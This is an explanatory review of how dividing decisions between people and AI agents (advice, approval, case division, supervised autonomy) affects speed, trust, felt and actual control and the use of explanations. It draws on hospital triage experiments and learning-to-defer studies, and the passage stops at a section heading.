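# How the division of work between people and AI agents affects speed, trust, control and the use of explanations

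## Ways of dividing decisions between a person and an AI agent

An AI agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about it and acts on it. When a person and an agent share a job, the way they divide decisions affects how fast the work goes, how far the person relies on the agent and how much control the person keeps. Researchers study this question as human-agent teaming. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies of it. They describe a team as people and agents who pursue shared goals, distribute responsibilities and keep coordinating.

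*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) simulates triage in a hospital during a pandemic. Patients arrive quickly, there are too few beds, and a doctor has to send each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. Patients get no care while they wait for a decision and may get worse, so a slow decision can do as much harm as a bad one. An agent can help the doctor with triage in several ways.

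Under **advice**, the agent reads each patient's record, estimates the chance of survival under each kind of care and recommends one. The doctor always makes the final decision and can choose a different kind of care.

Under **approval**, the agent prepares the placement and carries it out only after the doctor consents. She has the last word, as she does under advice, but she is asked to accept a finished decision rather than make one herself. If she has to approve everything and time is short, she may also get more requests than she can properly consider, a risk that *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) points out.

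In **case division**, the agent places some of the patients in the queue and the doctor places the others, and neither needs the other's consent. In van der Waa and colleagues' design, the agent looks for cases in which moral values are at stake. For example, if two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free, the agent passes both to the doctor and continues with the rest of the queue. The doctor can change the split, for instance by taking a patient back. Case division depends on telling easy cases from hard ones in advance, which Van den Bosch and colleagues warn may be more difficult than it seems.

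Under **supervised autonomy**, the agent decides where each patient goes while the doctor watches. Before the shift, she answers questions about her values, such as whether age should count or whether patients with children should come first, and the agent applies her answers. Some designs let the supervisor stop or reverse a decision, but in the triage design of van der Waa and colleagues, a doctor who disagrees with a decision can only change her instructions for the next round.

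These are four delegation structures. A delegation structure determines who does each sub-task, who decides the split, who can overrule whom, and when the person sees the work.

| Structure | Who does each sub-task | Who decides the split | Who can overrule | When the person sees the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Agent recommends, person decides every case | The designer, in advance | The person, by deciding otherwise | Before each decision |
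| Approval | Agent proposes and carries out, person consents or refuses | Whoever sets which actions need consent | The person, by refusing | Before each action |
| Case division | Person or agent decides the whole case | The agent, the person or a fixed rule | Usually the person, by taking a case back | Her own cases throughout, the agent's cases if she looks |
| Supervised autonomy | Agent decides every case, person watches | The designer, in advance | The person, or nobody until the task is over | During or after the agent's decision |

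The second question has an obvious answer except in case division, where deciding which cases go to whom is a separate job. The power to do this is called allocation authority, and either the person or the agent can hold it. For example, a doctor may hand routine patients to an agent, or the agent may pass on to the doctor the patients it declines. The doctor may end up with the same patients either way, but chooses them only in the first arrangement.

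Much of the literature classifies these arrangements by whether the person is in, on or off the "loop". Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, give the usual definitions. A human is in the loop when she must give informed approval to every element of the agent's behaviour, on the loop when she monitors the agent and steps in where necessary, and off the loop when the agent works without her. They class the human as on the loop when cases are divided between her and the agent and she can override it. These labels are useful, but they don't cover who has the authority to allocate decisions.

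They also leave out timing. A person can do her part before the agent starts, which matters where a radio link may fail or events move too fast for anyone to intervene. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) calls this prior control. Its example is a drone that photographs a village along a route its operator has drawn to avoid sacred buildings. The operator made the moral decision beforehand, and it holds as long as the village is the way she imagined it. If the drone meets a funeral procession, nobody has decided what it should do. Supervised autonomy in the hospital has the same weakness, because the doctor's answers before the shift have to cover patients she has not met yet.

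### Levels, stages and patterns

The idea of handing over a job by degrees goes back at least to research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how an operator can remotely control a vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. Its ten levels of automation became a standard vocabulary. At the lowest level the person does everything, around the middle the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the highest the computer acts without consulting anyone.

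The undersea research also distinguished between sharing control, where the person and computer work on one task at the same time, and trading control, where the person hands a task over completely and may later take it back. In one experimental system, an operator could record the motions for taking a nut off a bolt, have the computer carry them out, and take back control by moving a control stick or pressing a stop button. By these definitions, advice is a kind of sharing and case division is a kind of trading.

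A single scale of automation levels doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each of these four stages to a different degree. In triage, the stages would be collecting symptoms and age, estimating survival chances, choosing the ward, and booking the bed. An advisory agent may handle the first two stages entirely, help with the decision, and have no part in the booking. An agent that acts with the person's approval also books the bed. According to the paper, automation also changes what the person does and can add coordination work, so the person's remaining work is not simply the original work minus the agent's share.

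Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, object to any single ordered scale of autonomy because it lacks context and ignores differences between functions. Such a scale probably fits case division worst, because the agent is at the highest level for one patient and the lowest for the next.

Team design patterns use diagrams to show how a team shares out roles and responsibilities. Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues introduced them in 2019, and van Tuijn and colleagues present them as an expansion of older models of task and control allocation. In the version that van der Waa and colleagues use, a round figure stands for a person and a rectangular one for an agent. Each figure lifts blocks, which stand for tasks, and two figures under one block do that task together. Red blocks are moral decisions and blue blocks are all other tasks. A dashed arrow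 from one figure to another means that the first observes the second. Blocks also represent allocating and reallocating decisions, which the ladder could not show.

In these diagrams, people always have a heart, which represents their moral values. An agent that only advises needs no heart. An agent that sorts cases has half a heart, because it must recognise a morally charged case but cannot resolve it, and an agent that decides everything needs a whole one. The designers also list what each arrangement requires and which advantages and drawbacks they expect. One expected drawback of advice is that the recommendation sways the doctor without her noticing. These lists are predictions, and the diagrams show little about the person's state of mind, so experiments are needed to test whether a hurried doctor behaves as drawn.

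### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

**Speed** can mean time per decision or time per task, and one can change without the other. If a doctor spends 30 seconds on each of 16 patients, she needs eight minutes. Advice that takes ten seconds to read for each patient adds more than two and a half minutes. If an agent instead decides for half the patients, she finishes in four minutes, though she still spends 30 seconds on each of her own. Checking each of the agent's eight decisions for 15 seconds brings her total to six minutes. A study that reports only one of these times can make the same division of work look fast or slow, depending on which one it reports.

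**Trust** is a person's belief that the agent is competent (capacity trust) or ethical and sincere (moral trust), whereas **reliance** is behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Verhagen and colleagues had participants work with a simulated firefighting robot and rate it from 0 to 7 on sixteen one-word items, eight for each kind of trust. Participants could also mark an item as not fitting, for example if they thought sincerity made no sense for a machine.

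Reliance is the act of handing a case to the agent, accepting its output or letting its action stand. Verhagen and colleagues used software to log every override and computed an agreement rate, the proportion of the agent's allocations that a participant did not override. A participant who overrides three allocations out of twenty scores 0.85. They regard this rate as evidence about control, because an override is an active intervention. The seventeen untouched allocations are harder to interpret, because the participant may have checked them all and agreed or may not have looked at them.

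A log of acceptances also cannot show whether it was wise to accept. Over-reliance means accepting the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, so measuring either requires a standard for judging whether the agent is right. Unlike arithmetic, triage with too few beds mostly lacks such a standard, so Van den Bosch and colleagues had to ask a medical expert to judge, for each patient, which placements complied with the ethical guidelines.

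**Control** includes both how much control people feel they have and how much they exercise. To study felt control, van der Waa and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients", and used the answers to start an interview. They wrote the questionnaire themselves because no validated one existed. Exercised control can be seen in refusals, overrides, reallocated cases and changed instructions. Van den Bosch and colleagues caution that felt and actual control differ, partly because people vary in how much control over machines they already believe they have.

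**Use of explanations** is the easiest of the four to mismeasure. Researchers can tell from a log that someone opened an explanation, but to find out whether she read it they have to ask her to think aloud while she works, or test what she understood. Ratings are a separate measure. Van der Waa and colleagues collected some of theirs after the task, by showing people screenshots of the explanations and asking whether these had helped. People no longer had patients waiting at that point, so their ratings may reflect little of what they did during the task.

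### Meaningful human control

The concept of meaningful human control tries to establish when a person is really in charge of an agent, which overrides and feelings of control do not settle. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be accountable for a war crime committed by a machine. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven gave the concept two necessary conditions: the agent's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understands it and is responsible for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate these conditions for systems made up of people and AI.

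The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A triage agent tracks the hospital's reasons if its placements change when the hospital drops its priority for nurses infected on duty, for example, but not when something the hospital considers irrelevant changes.

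The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs the system or works with it properly understands, both technically and morally, what it does, what it can do and what effects it may have. Someone who supervises a self-driving car without knowing the traffic rules does not meet this condition. Nor would a doctor who approves placements without knowing that the agent treats a missing fitness score as a sign of poor health.

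Neither condition requires a person to watch each decision. Supervised autonomy can in principle satisfy both if the instructions were good and someone understands what the agent does with them. Approval can fail both if the doctor approves requests without considering them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which is not the case for a supervisor who answers for every placement but can't reverse any of them.

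Researchers disagree about the conditions themselves. Verhagen and colleagues report an argument that tracing alone should determine responsibility, because tracking is ambiguous about whether the reasons that count are those that actually move people or those that ought to. Van der Waa and colleagues summarise a more practical approach from a NATO research group, which holds that people need to make informed choices early enough to influence the system. This makes speed part of the definition.

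Van den Bosch and colleagues propose to measure three components of control. Subjective control is how much control the person feels they have. They estimate normative control from the proportion of the team's decisions that comply with official guidelines. For moral control, they ask about the person's values beforehand and score each decision against them. For example, if someone has said that married patients should come first, sending a married patient to intensive care scores +1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The moral score is the average over all patients. They call compliance with guidelines a weak measure, since a team can comply by coincidence when nobody is in control. The moral score seems to have the same weakness. Verhagen and colleagues instead combine questionnaires, knowledge tests and logged behaviour into one score.

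### Types of explanation

If control requires understanding, the agent has to make its decisions understandable, and there are several ways to do so.

A **confidence explanation** gives the person the agent's level of confidence and, ideally, the basis for it. A minimal example would be "Correct in 42 of 50 similar past cases." Showing those cases would explain more, but a triage doctor may not have time to read them.

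A **feature explanation** shows which facts of the case weighed most in the agent's decision. In the firefighting study of Verhagen and colleagues, the agent predicts how morally sensitive a decision is, on a scale from zero to six, and a bar chart shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The chart uses a method called SHAP, which starts from an average prediction and calculates how much each feature raises or lowers it, so that the average plus all the contributions equals the result. For a simple linear formula, this can be done by hand. In the formula for sending in firefighters to rescue a victim, each minute that the building can still stand lowers the predicted sensitivity by 0.05. If a building has 20 minutes less than average, that feature therefore adds 1.0 to the prediction.

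Such charts are quick to read and can expose a bias, for example if marital status carries weight where the guidelines forbid it. They do not explain why a feature matters, and van der Waa and colleagues cite research in which feature explanations proved unreliable or misleading.

A **contrastive explanation** gives the reason for choosing one option over another, such as "the ward and not intensive care, because the symptoms are moderate and the patient is fit". This is close to how people answer a "why" question, but the agent has to know which alternative the person has in mind. Sometimes this is obvious, as when a doctor is about to go against the agent's advice. The agent can then explain why it recommended its option over hers and point out something she overlooked. In case division, it can explain why a patient is on her list and not its own.

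A **consequence explanation** helps a person make a decision herself by showing what may follow from each option. In the firefighting task, for example, a robot finds an injured victim in a burning office. If it puts out the fire first, falling iron may block the exit; if it evacuates the victim first, the fire may spread. Verhagen and colleagues describe consequence explanations as more ethical and feature explanations as more technical. They wrote the consequence explanations by hand before the study, so these explanations don't show how the agent reached its prediction.

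## Three divisions of work compared in one hospital triage task

Two experiments at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested the effect of the delegation structure by changing it while keeping the hospital triage task the same. Van der Waa and colleagues ran one with seven health professionals in November 2020. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran the other with 21 people without medical training in February 2021. Participants first triaged patients alone, then worked with an agent under advice, case division and supervised autonomy. Neither experiment included approval.

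### The task

Each round has 16 patients. The participant can open a patient's card to see their symptom severity, fitness, age, profession and family situation. She then sends the patient to intensive care, to a ward or home. In the experiment with lay participants, there were nine beds, three in intensive care and six in the ward. Participants didn't know how many patients were coming.

The simulation updates each patient's health based on their symptoms, their fitness and any care they are getting. Illnesses progress much faster than in real life, so a participant who hesitates over one patient may see another get worse or die. A bar at the top of the screen shows occupied beds, recoveries and deaths.

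Participants followed a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for "code black", the point at which hospitals can no longer give everyone normal care. Doctors must then do what is best for patients as a group, even if that is worse for an individual patient. For example, the guidelines give some priority to younger patients and to healthcare workers infected on duty. Where the guidelines left gaps, such as whether a fit older patient should come before an unfit younger one, participants could follow their own values.

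The health professionals found the simulation fairly realistic, giving it an average of about 76 out of 100 both for matching their idea of triage and for reproducing the pressures they would expect in reality. Two of them thought the patients arrived too fast.

### How the agents placed patients

The agents were simple programs. For the advising agent, van der Waa and colleagues asked ten non-experts where they would send each of the 16 patients if there were enough beds. The agent recommended the most popular choice, or the next most popular if no bed of that kind was free.

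The agents for case division and supervised autonomy used a formula. Before the case-division round, each professional answered four questions about whether age, profession, gender and having children should affect priority. The agent then calculated a score for every patient:

score = symptom score + preference score

A patient's score starts at 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild ones. Each preference adds 0.25 if the patient has the favoured trait and subtracts 0.25 if not. An answer of "no priority" leaves the score unchanged. Patients who score 2.5 or more go to intensive care, those who score below 1.5 go home, and the rest go to the ward.

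Suppose a doctor wants to prioritise people under 60, medical workers and parents, and has no preference about gender. Three preferences are then active, and the formula gives these results:

| Patient | Symptom score | Preference score | Total | Placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse, 45, with children, average symptoms | 2 | +0.75 | 2.75 | Intensive care |
| Retired teacher, 70, no children, average symptoms | 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 | Home |
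| Retired teacher, 70, no children, severe symptoms | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 | Ward |

The nurse gets the most care available, while the first teacher, who is equally ill, gets none. The second teacher is sicker than the nurse but still gets less care. A doctor who says that parents should come first may only mean that being a parent should break a tie. The formula cannot record that, and three mild preferences together can outweigh a difference in symptoms. It also leaves out fitness, although fitness affects who survives in the simulation.

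When two patients tied for the last bed, the autonomous agent gave it to whoever came first, whereas the case-division agent would have passed both to the professional.

Van den Bosch and colleagues used a different formula. Their agent rated fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status from −1 to +1 each and added the average to the symptom score. If a participant had no preference about age or profession, the agent used values from the guidelines. Patients needed a score of at least 3 for intensive care and at least 2 for the ward.

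In the paper's example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness. An unmarried male librarian aged 28 scores 1.2 and goes home, while a married female nurse aged 62 scores 2.6 and goes to the ward.

These thresholds are the same as the symptom scores for severe and moderate illness, so any negative total for the five traits moves a severely or moderately ill patient down a level, but moving up a level takes the maximum on all five. For example, if a participant has no preferences, a severely ill 70-year-old of average fitness gets −0.5 for age, which becomes −0.1 after dividing by five. The patient then scores 2.9 and goes to the ward even if all three intensive care beds are empty. Under supervised autonomy, this formula placed every patient.

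### What the health professionals reported

Each professional spent about two hours with an interviewer, thinking aloud during the rounds and answering questions after them. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The researchers did not report decision times, so the professionals' comments about speed are impressions.

**With advice**, the seven participants found the work strenuous but felt in control. All seven felt strongly responsible for the patients' well-being (4.6 out of 5 on average) and thought their decisions fitted both the guidelines and their own values. Most said they could cope with the time pressure and that seeing each patient's chance of survival under each kind of care helped.

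The way the professionals used the advice casts some doubt on this sense of control. When the agent agreed with them, they took that as confirmation, and when it disagreed, many changed their decision. The advice came from the ten non-experts, but the professionals assumed it reflected what doctors in general would do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one of them said. Van der Waa and colleagues did not count how often the professionals changed their minds, but at least some gave up their own judgement for that of laypeople while feeling fully in charge.

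A related experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), participants did pandemic triage with an agent that gave biased advice, and they did not correct for the bias.

**Case division** felt faster than advice, which the professionals liked. They could concentrate on their own patients, and one left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner. All the professionals said they trusted the agent's decisions about its own patients, mainly because they understood how it divided the work.

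However, most of them found it hard to keep an overview. When the agent puts someone in the last intensive care bed, the doctor can no longer give that bed to her next patient. Five professionals felt they had to keep watching all the patients, including the agent's, and found this too much work. Case division spares the doctor some decisions, but she still has to know what the agent decides when they share beds. This should be less of a problem in jobs where one case doesn't affect the next.

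Two professionals felt no such pressure. They had noticed that the agent followed the values they had given it, so they left its patients to it and had more time for their own. These counts can't be quite right, because they add up to seven even though one professional missed this round for technical reasons.

Participants felt slightly less responsible than with advice, at 4.2 out of 5, which is a small difference for so few people. They all liked being able to overrule the agent's split and said it made them feel more in control. Yet two of them kept the agent's split without reading its reasons, because reading took too long. The option to intervene may make people feel in control even when they have no time to use it.

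**Supervised autonomy**, which had no override, made all the participants uncomfortable. Two said this was because of the pace, and two said it was because they couldn't overrule the agent. One no longer felt like a member of the team because they had no say in the decisions. The participants did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions, and four had little motivation to supervise it.

Distrust does not fully explain this, since three professionals said they understood the agent's reasoning and that this gave them some trust in it, and two said it had followed the values they had stated. None of them experienced stating those values as a form of control, though it was formally their main means of control in this round. People may need to see a link between their instruction and its result before they recognise prior control as theirs. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the agent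 could show the likely results of an instruction, for example by simulating its own behaviour.

Six of the seven professionals liked supervised autonomy least. The seventh preferred it, but only if the person could overrule the agent. Advice was the most popular structure, though the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports that three professionals preferred advice, that five ranked it first, and that all of them preferred it. Two wanted advice combined with case division, which may explain the difference between three and five.

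### Why the professionals seldom opened explanations

The agents offered explanations in the patient overview, on the patient's card, and when a professional was about to go against the agent. The professionals afterwards called the explanations useful, but they seldom used them during the task.

Participants made little use of the explanations mainly because they lacked time. When the AI gave them advice, they felt too rushed to take the explanations in, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". When cases were divided between them and the AI, four said they made little use of the explanations, yet everyone answered yes when the interviewer asked whether explanations were important. Several asked for pictures instead of text.

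The professionals did use the survival statistics that came with the advice. Five of them wished they had these numbers in the case-division round and thought of them as an explanation of the agent's reasoning, although the designers had not presented them that way. The professionals probably wanted something they could take in at a glance while deciding.

Under supervised autonomy, the agent made the decisions. Five of the seven participants read some of its explanations, two only when they disagreed with the agent and three out of general curiosity. The other two seldom did because the agent was too fast, even though they no longer had to make the decisions themselves. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one of them said. All seven felt they learned more from watching the agent than from reading its explanations.

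Trust also led one professional to ignore the explanations, because he believed the agent represented other doctors. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. If they are right, people who rely on the agent too much won't read the explanations meant to prevent over-reliance. The interviews can't separate this bias from time pressure, since every round was rushed. Giving some participants more time would have shown whether those who trusted the agent then read more of the explanations.

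### What the lay participants did

The lay participants were 19 to 47 years old, had higher education and played the role of a doctor. After the solo round, they worked under the three structures in random order. Van den Bosch and colleagues used this experiment to try out their three measures of control.

For subjective control, participants filled in a questionnaire after each round and said how content they were with the decisions about four randomly chosen patients. For normative control, the medical expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience, judged all 64 patients in the experiment. The moral scores are based on preferences participants stated after the solo round.

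| Measure | Alone | Advice | Case division | Supervised autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with guidelines | Lowest | Second highest | Highest | Not significantly different from alone |
| Surviving patients | Fewer | More | More | Fewer |
| Moral load | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Felt control | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
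| Moral score (−1 to +1) | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Over all rounds, only 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Participants could not always comply, because the nurse judged each patient without considering how many beds were free. If a fourth patient needs intensive care and there are three beds, any decision the participant makes counts as a violation.

The nurse's method also penalises planning ahead. The guidelines call for intensive care for a severely ill patient who is fit enough to survive on the ward, but a participant who expects worse cases may choose the ward to save the bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants did this and complied better overall as a result, but acknowledge that their design can't show this.

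More patients survived under advice and case division than when participants worked alone or the agent decided everything. Advice probably kept the most patients alive, since its result differed from that of case division and its advantage over working alone was much clearer (t = 7.1, against 2.26 for case division). The survival statistics shown with the advice may have helped. Case division came first for following the guidelines.

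One reason for caution about these rankings is that each structure had its own set of 16 patients, similar to the other sets but not identical, and every participant saw the same sets. If the patients in the case-division round were easier to place, compliance would be higher for everyone in that round, and randomizing the order of rounds would not correct for this. The sets should have been rotated between structures.

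The solo round always came first, so some of the improvement under advice and case division could come from practice. The paper also reports six pairwise comparisons for each outcome without mentioning a correction for multiple tests. With a strict correction, the difference in compliance between advice and autonomy would no longer be significant. The differences in survival between case division and working alone, and between advice and case division, would also lose significance. The advantage of case division over autonomy would remain significant for both outcomes.

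Even that advantage is weak evidence about autonomy in general. In the autonomous round, participants could not intervene once the agent had started, so compliance depended almost entirely on the formula. A formula that sends a severely ill 70-year-old to the ward while intensive care is empty will score badly whoever supervises it. With a better formula, autonomy might have scored highest.

Participants reported a lower moral load under autonomy than in any other round. They rated how responsible they felt, how uncomfortable they were with their choices, and how far they had to make choices that the guidelines didn't settle or that they would be reluctant to make in real life. Three of the four statements they rated were about their own choices, and they made none under autonomy, so the lower score is partly a result of how the questions were written. Participants also liked the task less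 in this round and found it less believable, and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved.

#### The failed measure of moral control

The moral scores were close to zero in every round, with no statistically significant difference from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to the way they asked about people's values, rather than to those values having no influence on decisions. Participants answered short, abstract questions, such as whether married people should have priority, and probably didn't think about them very deeply.

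The result for autonomy suggests that the scoring was also at fault. In that round, the agent applied a formula containing the participant's preferences to every patient, but the average score was still −0.14. A measure of whether decisions follow someone's values should be clearly positive when a program uses those values to decide.

The likely problem is that the score ignores medical need. If a participant favours married patients and a married patient with mild symptoms goes home, the decision counts as −1. But someone who favours married patients may not want to admit one who is barely ill. A better test would compare equally ill patients who differ only in the trait and check which one gets the bed.

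### Why the two groups differ on control

The professionals said they had no control under supervised autonomy, whereas the lay participants' ratings of control did not differ significantly between structures. The two groups answered different questions, so these findings do not necessarily conflict.

The interviewer asked the professionals directly about control and followed up on their answers. The lay participants rated four statements: that it was hard to keep an overview, that they felt time pressure, that they had made appropriate decisions for most patients, and that their decisions had led to a good distribution of care. None of these statements was about whether the participant could influence the agent. Someone who watched an agent do a decent job without being able to stop it could rate all four favourably. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that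 a participant might approve of how care was distributed without having felt any control, or might rate only her own decisions and not the agent's.

They still conclude that their measures of subjective control can distinguish between structures. But they found differences in moral load, liking and believability, not in the ratings of control. Contentment with decisions was lowest under autonomy, but not significantly.

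The small samples also limit the conclusions. The test of felt control included 19 people and gave a p-value just above 0.10, so it neither establishes a difference between the structures nor shows that they felt the same. The interviews with seven professionals are better for identifying what can bother people about an arrangement than for estimating how common each complaint is.

The order of the rounds may have exaggerated the professionals' reaction. They all worked alone first, then with advice, then under case division and finally under autonomy, so they lost a little more of the work each time. The last round also came at the end of a two-hour session. The lay participants had the three structures in random order, so order is less likely to have skewed their comparison. Still, the professionals' main complaint was that they couldn't intervene, which would have been true of the autonomous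 round whenever it took place.

Professional experience may also play a part, because people who have done triage know what it is like to be responsible for a patient and may mind more when they can't correct a bad decision. The experiments can't show this, because the groups also differed in their questions, the order of their rounds and the formula their agents used.

The lack of an override is probably the most important limitation for designers of such a system. Moving from case division to autonomy both gave the agent all the decisions and removed the person's power to reverse them. Nobody tested the version the seventh professional asked for, in which the agent decides every case but the doctor can stop it.

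Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which Davy van de Sande and two co-authors say that clinicians overseeing medical AI need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. When the agent worked autonomously, the professionals had no authority to challenge it and no practical ability to intervene, and several also had too little time. They were right to feel that they had no control. An override would give them authority, but this agent works so fast that they might still not have time to use it.

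It is also unclear whether case division worked the same way in both experiments. The professionals could overrule the agent's proposals for who would take each patient. According to the paper's summary, the lay participants assigned some patients to the agent. But according to its appendix, the agent passed patients to the participants when the patients' scores were within half a point of each other, and participants could take over a patient when the right bed was not available. The published code for the task, MATRX's *Meaningful Human Control over agents in a code black pandemic triage task*, fits the appendix better because the agent keeps the clear cases and gives participants the dilemmas. The high compliance under case division could therefore come from the agent's choice of patients, from the participants' choice, or from participants having fewer patients to place.

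## Who decides which cases go to the agent

It matters who assigns the cases, because dividing them between a person and an agent can only beat the better of the two working alone if the cases are assigned well. The person or the agent can assign them, or a rule can determine who gets each case. The rule can be fixed, such as "children always go to the doctor", or a program can learn it from records of who got which cases right.

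The line between an agent and a rule is unclear. In the experiments where an AI delegated cases to people, researchers wrote a rule that compared two estimates of accuracy, and the software applied it. The designers therefore keep some of the authority to allocate cases even when "the AI decides".

### The ideal rule

Ideally, each case goes to whichever party is likelier to get it right, after counting the cost of the person's time. If V is the value of a right decision over a wrong one, C is the cost of the person's time per case, and the AI costs almost nothing to run, the person should get a case when

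V × (person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) > C

Suppose there are 100 cases. On 60 of them, the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 75%. On the other 40, the AI is right 55% of the time and the person 80%.

| Who handles the cases | Right among the 60 | Right among the 40 | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| Person alone | 45 | 32 | 77 |
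| Perfect split | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Split that sorts 70% of each type correctly | 53.4 | 29 | 82.4 |

In the perfect split, the person and the AI are no better at the task than when working alone, so the ten extra right answers come entirely from the sorting. Tossing a coin for each case would give 78 right answers, fewer than leaving everything to the AI. With these numbers, the sorter has to place about 55% of the cases correctly before dividing the work is worthwhile. Poor sorting can also waste time, since the person handles 46 cases in the 70% split and 40 in the perfect split.

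Now suppose a right decision is worth £20 and the person's time costs £3 per case. On the second type, she is right 25 percentage points more often than the AI, which is worth £5 per case, so she should take those cases. If her time costs £6 per case, the AI should handle everything, even the cases it often gets wrong. A person who sorts the cases also has to look at every one, which uses up some of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

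The rule assumes that each case has a right answer and doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions mostly fail in triage when there are too few beds, so researchers have tested allocation on simpler tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph.

### How a program learns when to defer

To apply the rule, the sorter needs estimates of how likely the AI is to be right on each case and how likely the person is. Methods called "learning to defer" estimate both from training data that contain the correct answer to each case and a person's answer, which may be wrong.

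*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) used a method developed by Raghu and colleagues that trains two models. The first classifies images, and its confidence serves as an estimate of its accuracy. The second predicts how likely a person is to classify an image correctly. If that likelihood is higher than the first model's confidence, the system sends the image to the person.

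For example, the classifier may be 55% confident that a distorted photograph shows a bear, while the other model estimates that a person has an 80% chance of recognising the animal, so the person gets the photograph. If the figures are 97% for the classifier and 94% for the person, the AI keeps it. This version ignores the cost of time, but a designer could include it by subtracting C/V from the person's figure before comparing the two.

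The method fails if the confidence figures are wrong. A classifier that is 95% confident about images it gets right only 70% of the time will keep many that it should pass on. The second model also needs many human answers, and what it learns depends on who gave them. Hemmer and colleagues trained theirs on one randomly chosen answer per image from a pool of 145 crowd workers. Their model could therefore learn what people in general find hard, but nothing about the particular person who would receive the images.

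A cruder method omits the second model and uses people's average accuracy as the estimate for every case. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues used this method in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019; published in a journal in 2022). They also let people sort the cases, so the two approaches can be compared.

### People who delegate badly

There is little evidence on allocation. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered over 100 experiments on people working with AI, but *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small subset involved structured delegation of decisions. The conclusions therefore depend on a few individual studies.

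In the first experiment of Fügener and colleagues, 449 crowd workers each classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten answers. One group worked alone. Another learned how accurate an AI was overall and could then hand it any image. These participants didn't see the AI's answer but were paid if it was right, so they had no financial reason to keep an image that the AI was more likely to get right.

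For the third group, the researchers calculated what would happen if the AI delegated. The AI used its own answer for an image if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used the participant's answer.

| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
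| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |
| Either the person or the AI is right | 89.9% |

The last row shows the best possible result, which would require knowing in advance who would be right about each image. The AI's simple rule came close. People who could delegate did not do significantly better than those who worked alone, and they would have earned more by giving every image to the AI.

Fügener and colleagues blame poor delegation on a lack of metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one knows. Among the easier images, participants delegated the harder ones more often. But on the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, where delegation could help most, the delegation rate was unrelated to difficulty.

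A second experiment with 453 people tested other explanations. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before, a second was advised to delegate whenever they were not fully certain, and for a third the software applied that rule automatically. The first group delegated 13% of images and reached 74.8% accuracy. The other two delegated about 34%, but accuracy rose only to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation. Even with the rule, people and AI together did about as well as the AI alone.

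People's certainty predicted their accuracy to some extent. In the group without a rule, participants were right on 87% of the images they kept and felt fully certain about, but on only 43% of the kept images they felt least certain about. If the 87% also held under automatic delegation, the overall result implies that the AI was right on only about 59% of the images it received, far below its average of 77%. The images that people found hard may often have been hard for the AI too. Fügener and colleagues raise another possibility, that some participants overstated their certainty to keep their images. Either way, a person who knows only the AI's average accuracy can't tell whether it will do better than she will on a given image.

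The researchers also conclude that participants were not reluctant to use the AI, because they delegated more once they had a rule and did so in line with their stated certainty. Their third experiment casts some doubt on this. After every image, 141 people saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer. They still delegated only 12% of images, the same as a group without feedback, and half of them delegated no more than one image in 100. Their accuracy was 54%, when the AI would have given them 77%. Some of these crowd workers may have been careless, since accuracy was much lower than in the earlier experiments. But trouble judging difficulty doesn't seem enough to explain why people delegated so little after repeatedly seeing the AI outperform them.

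### Telling people about the AI and the task

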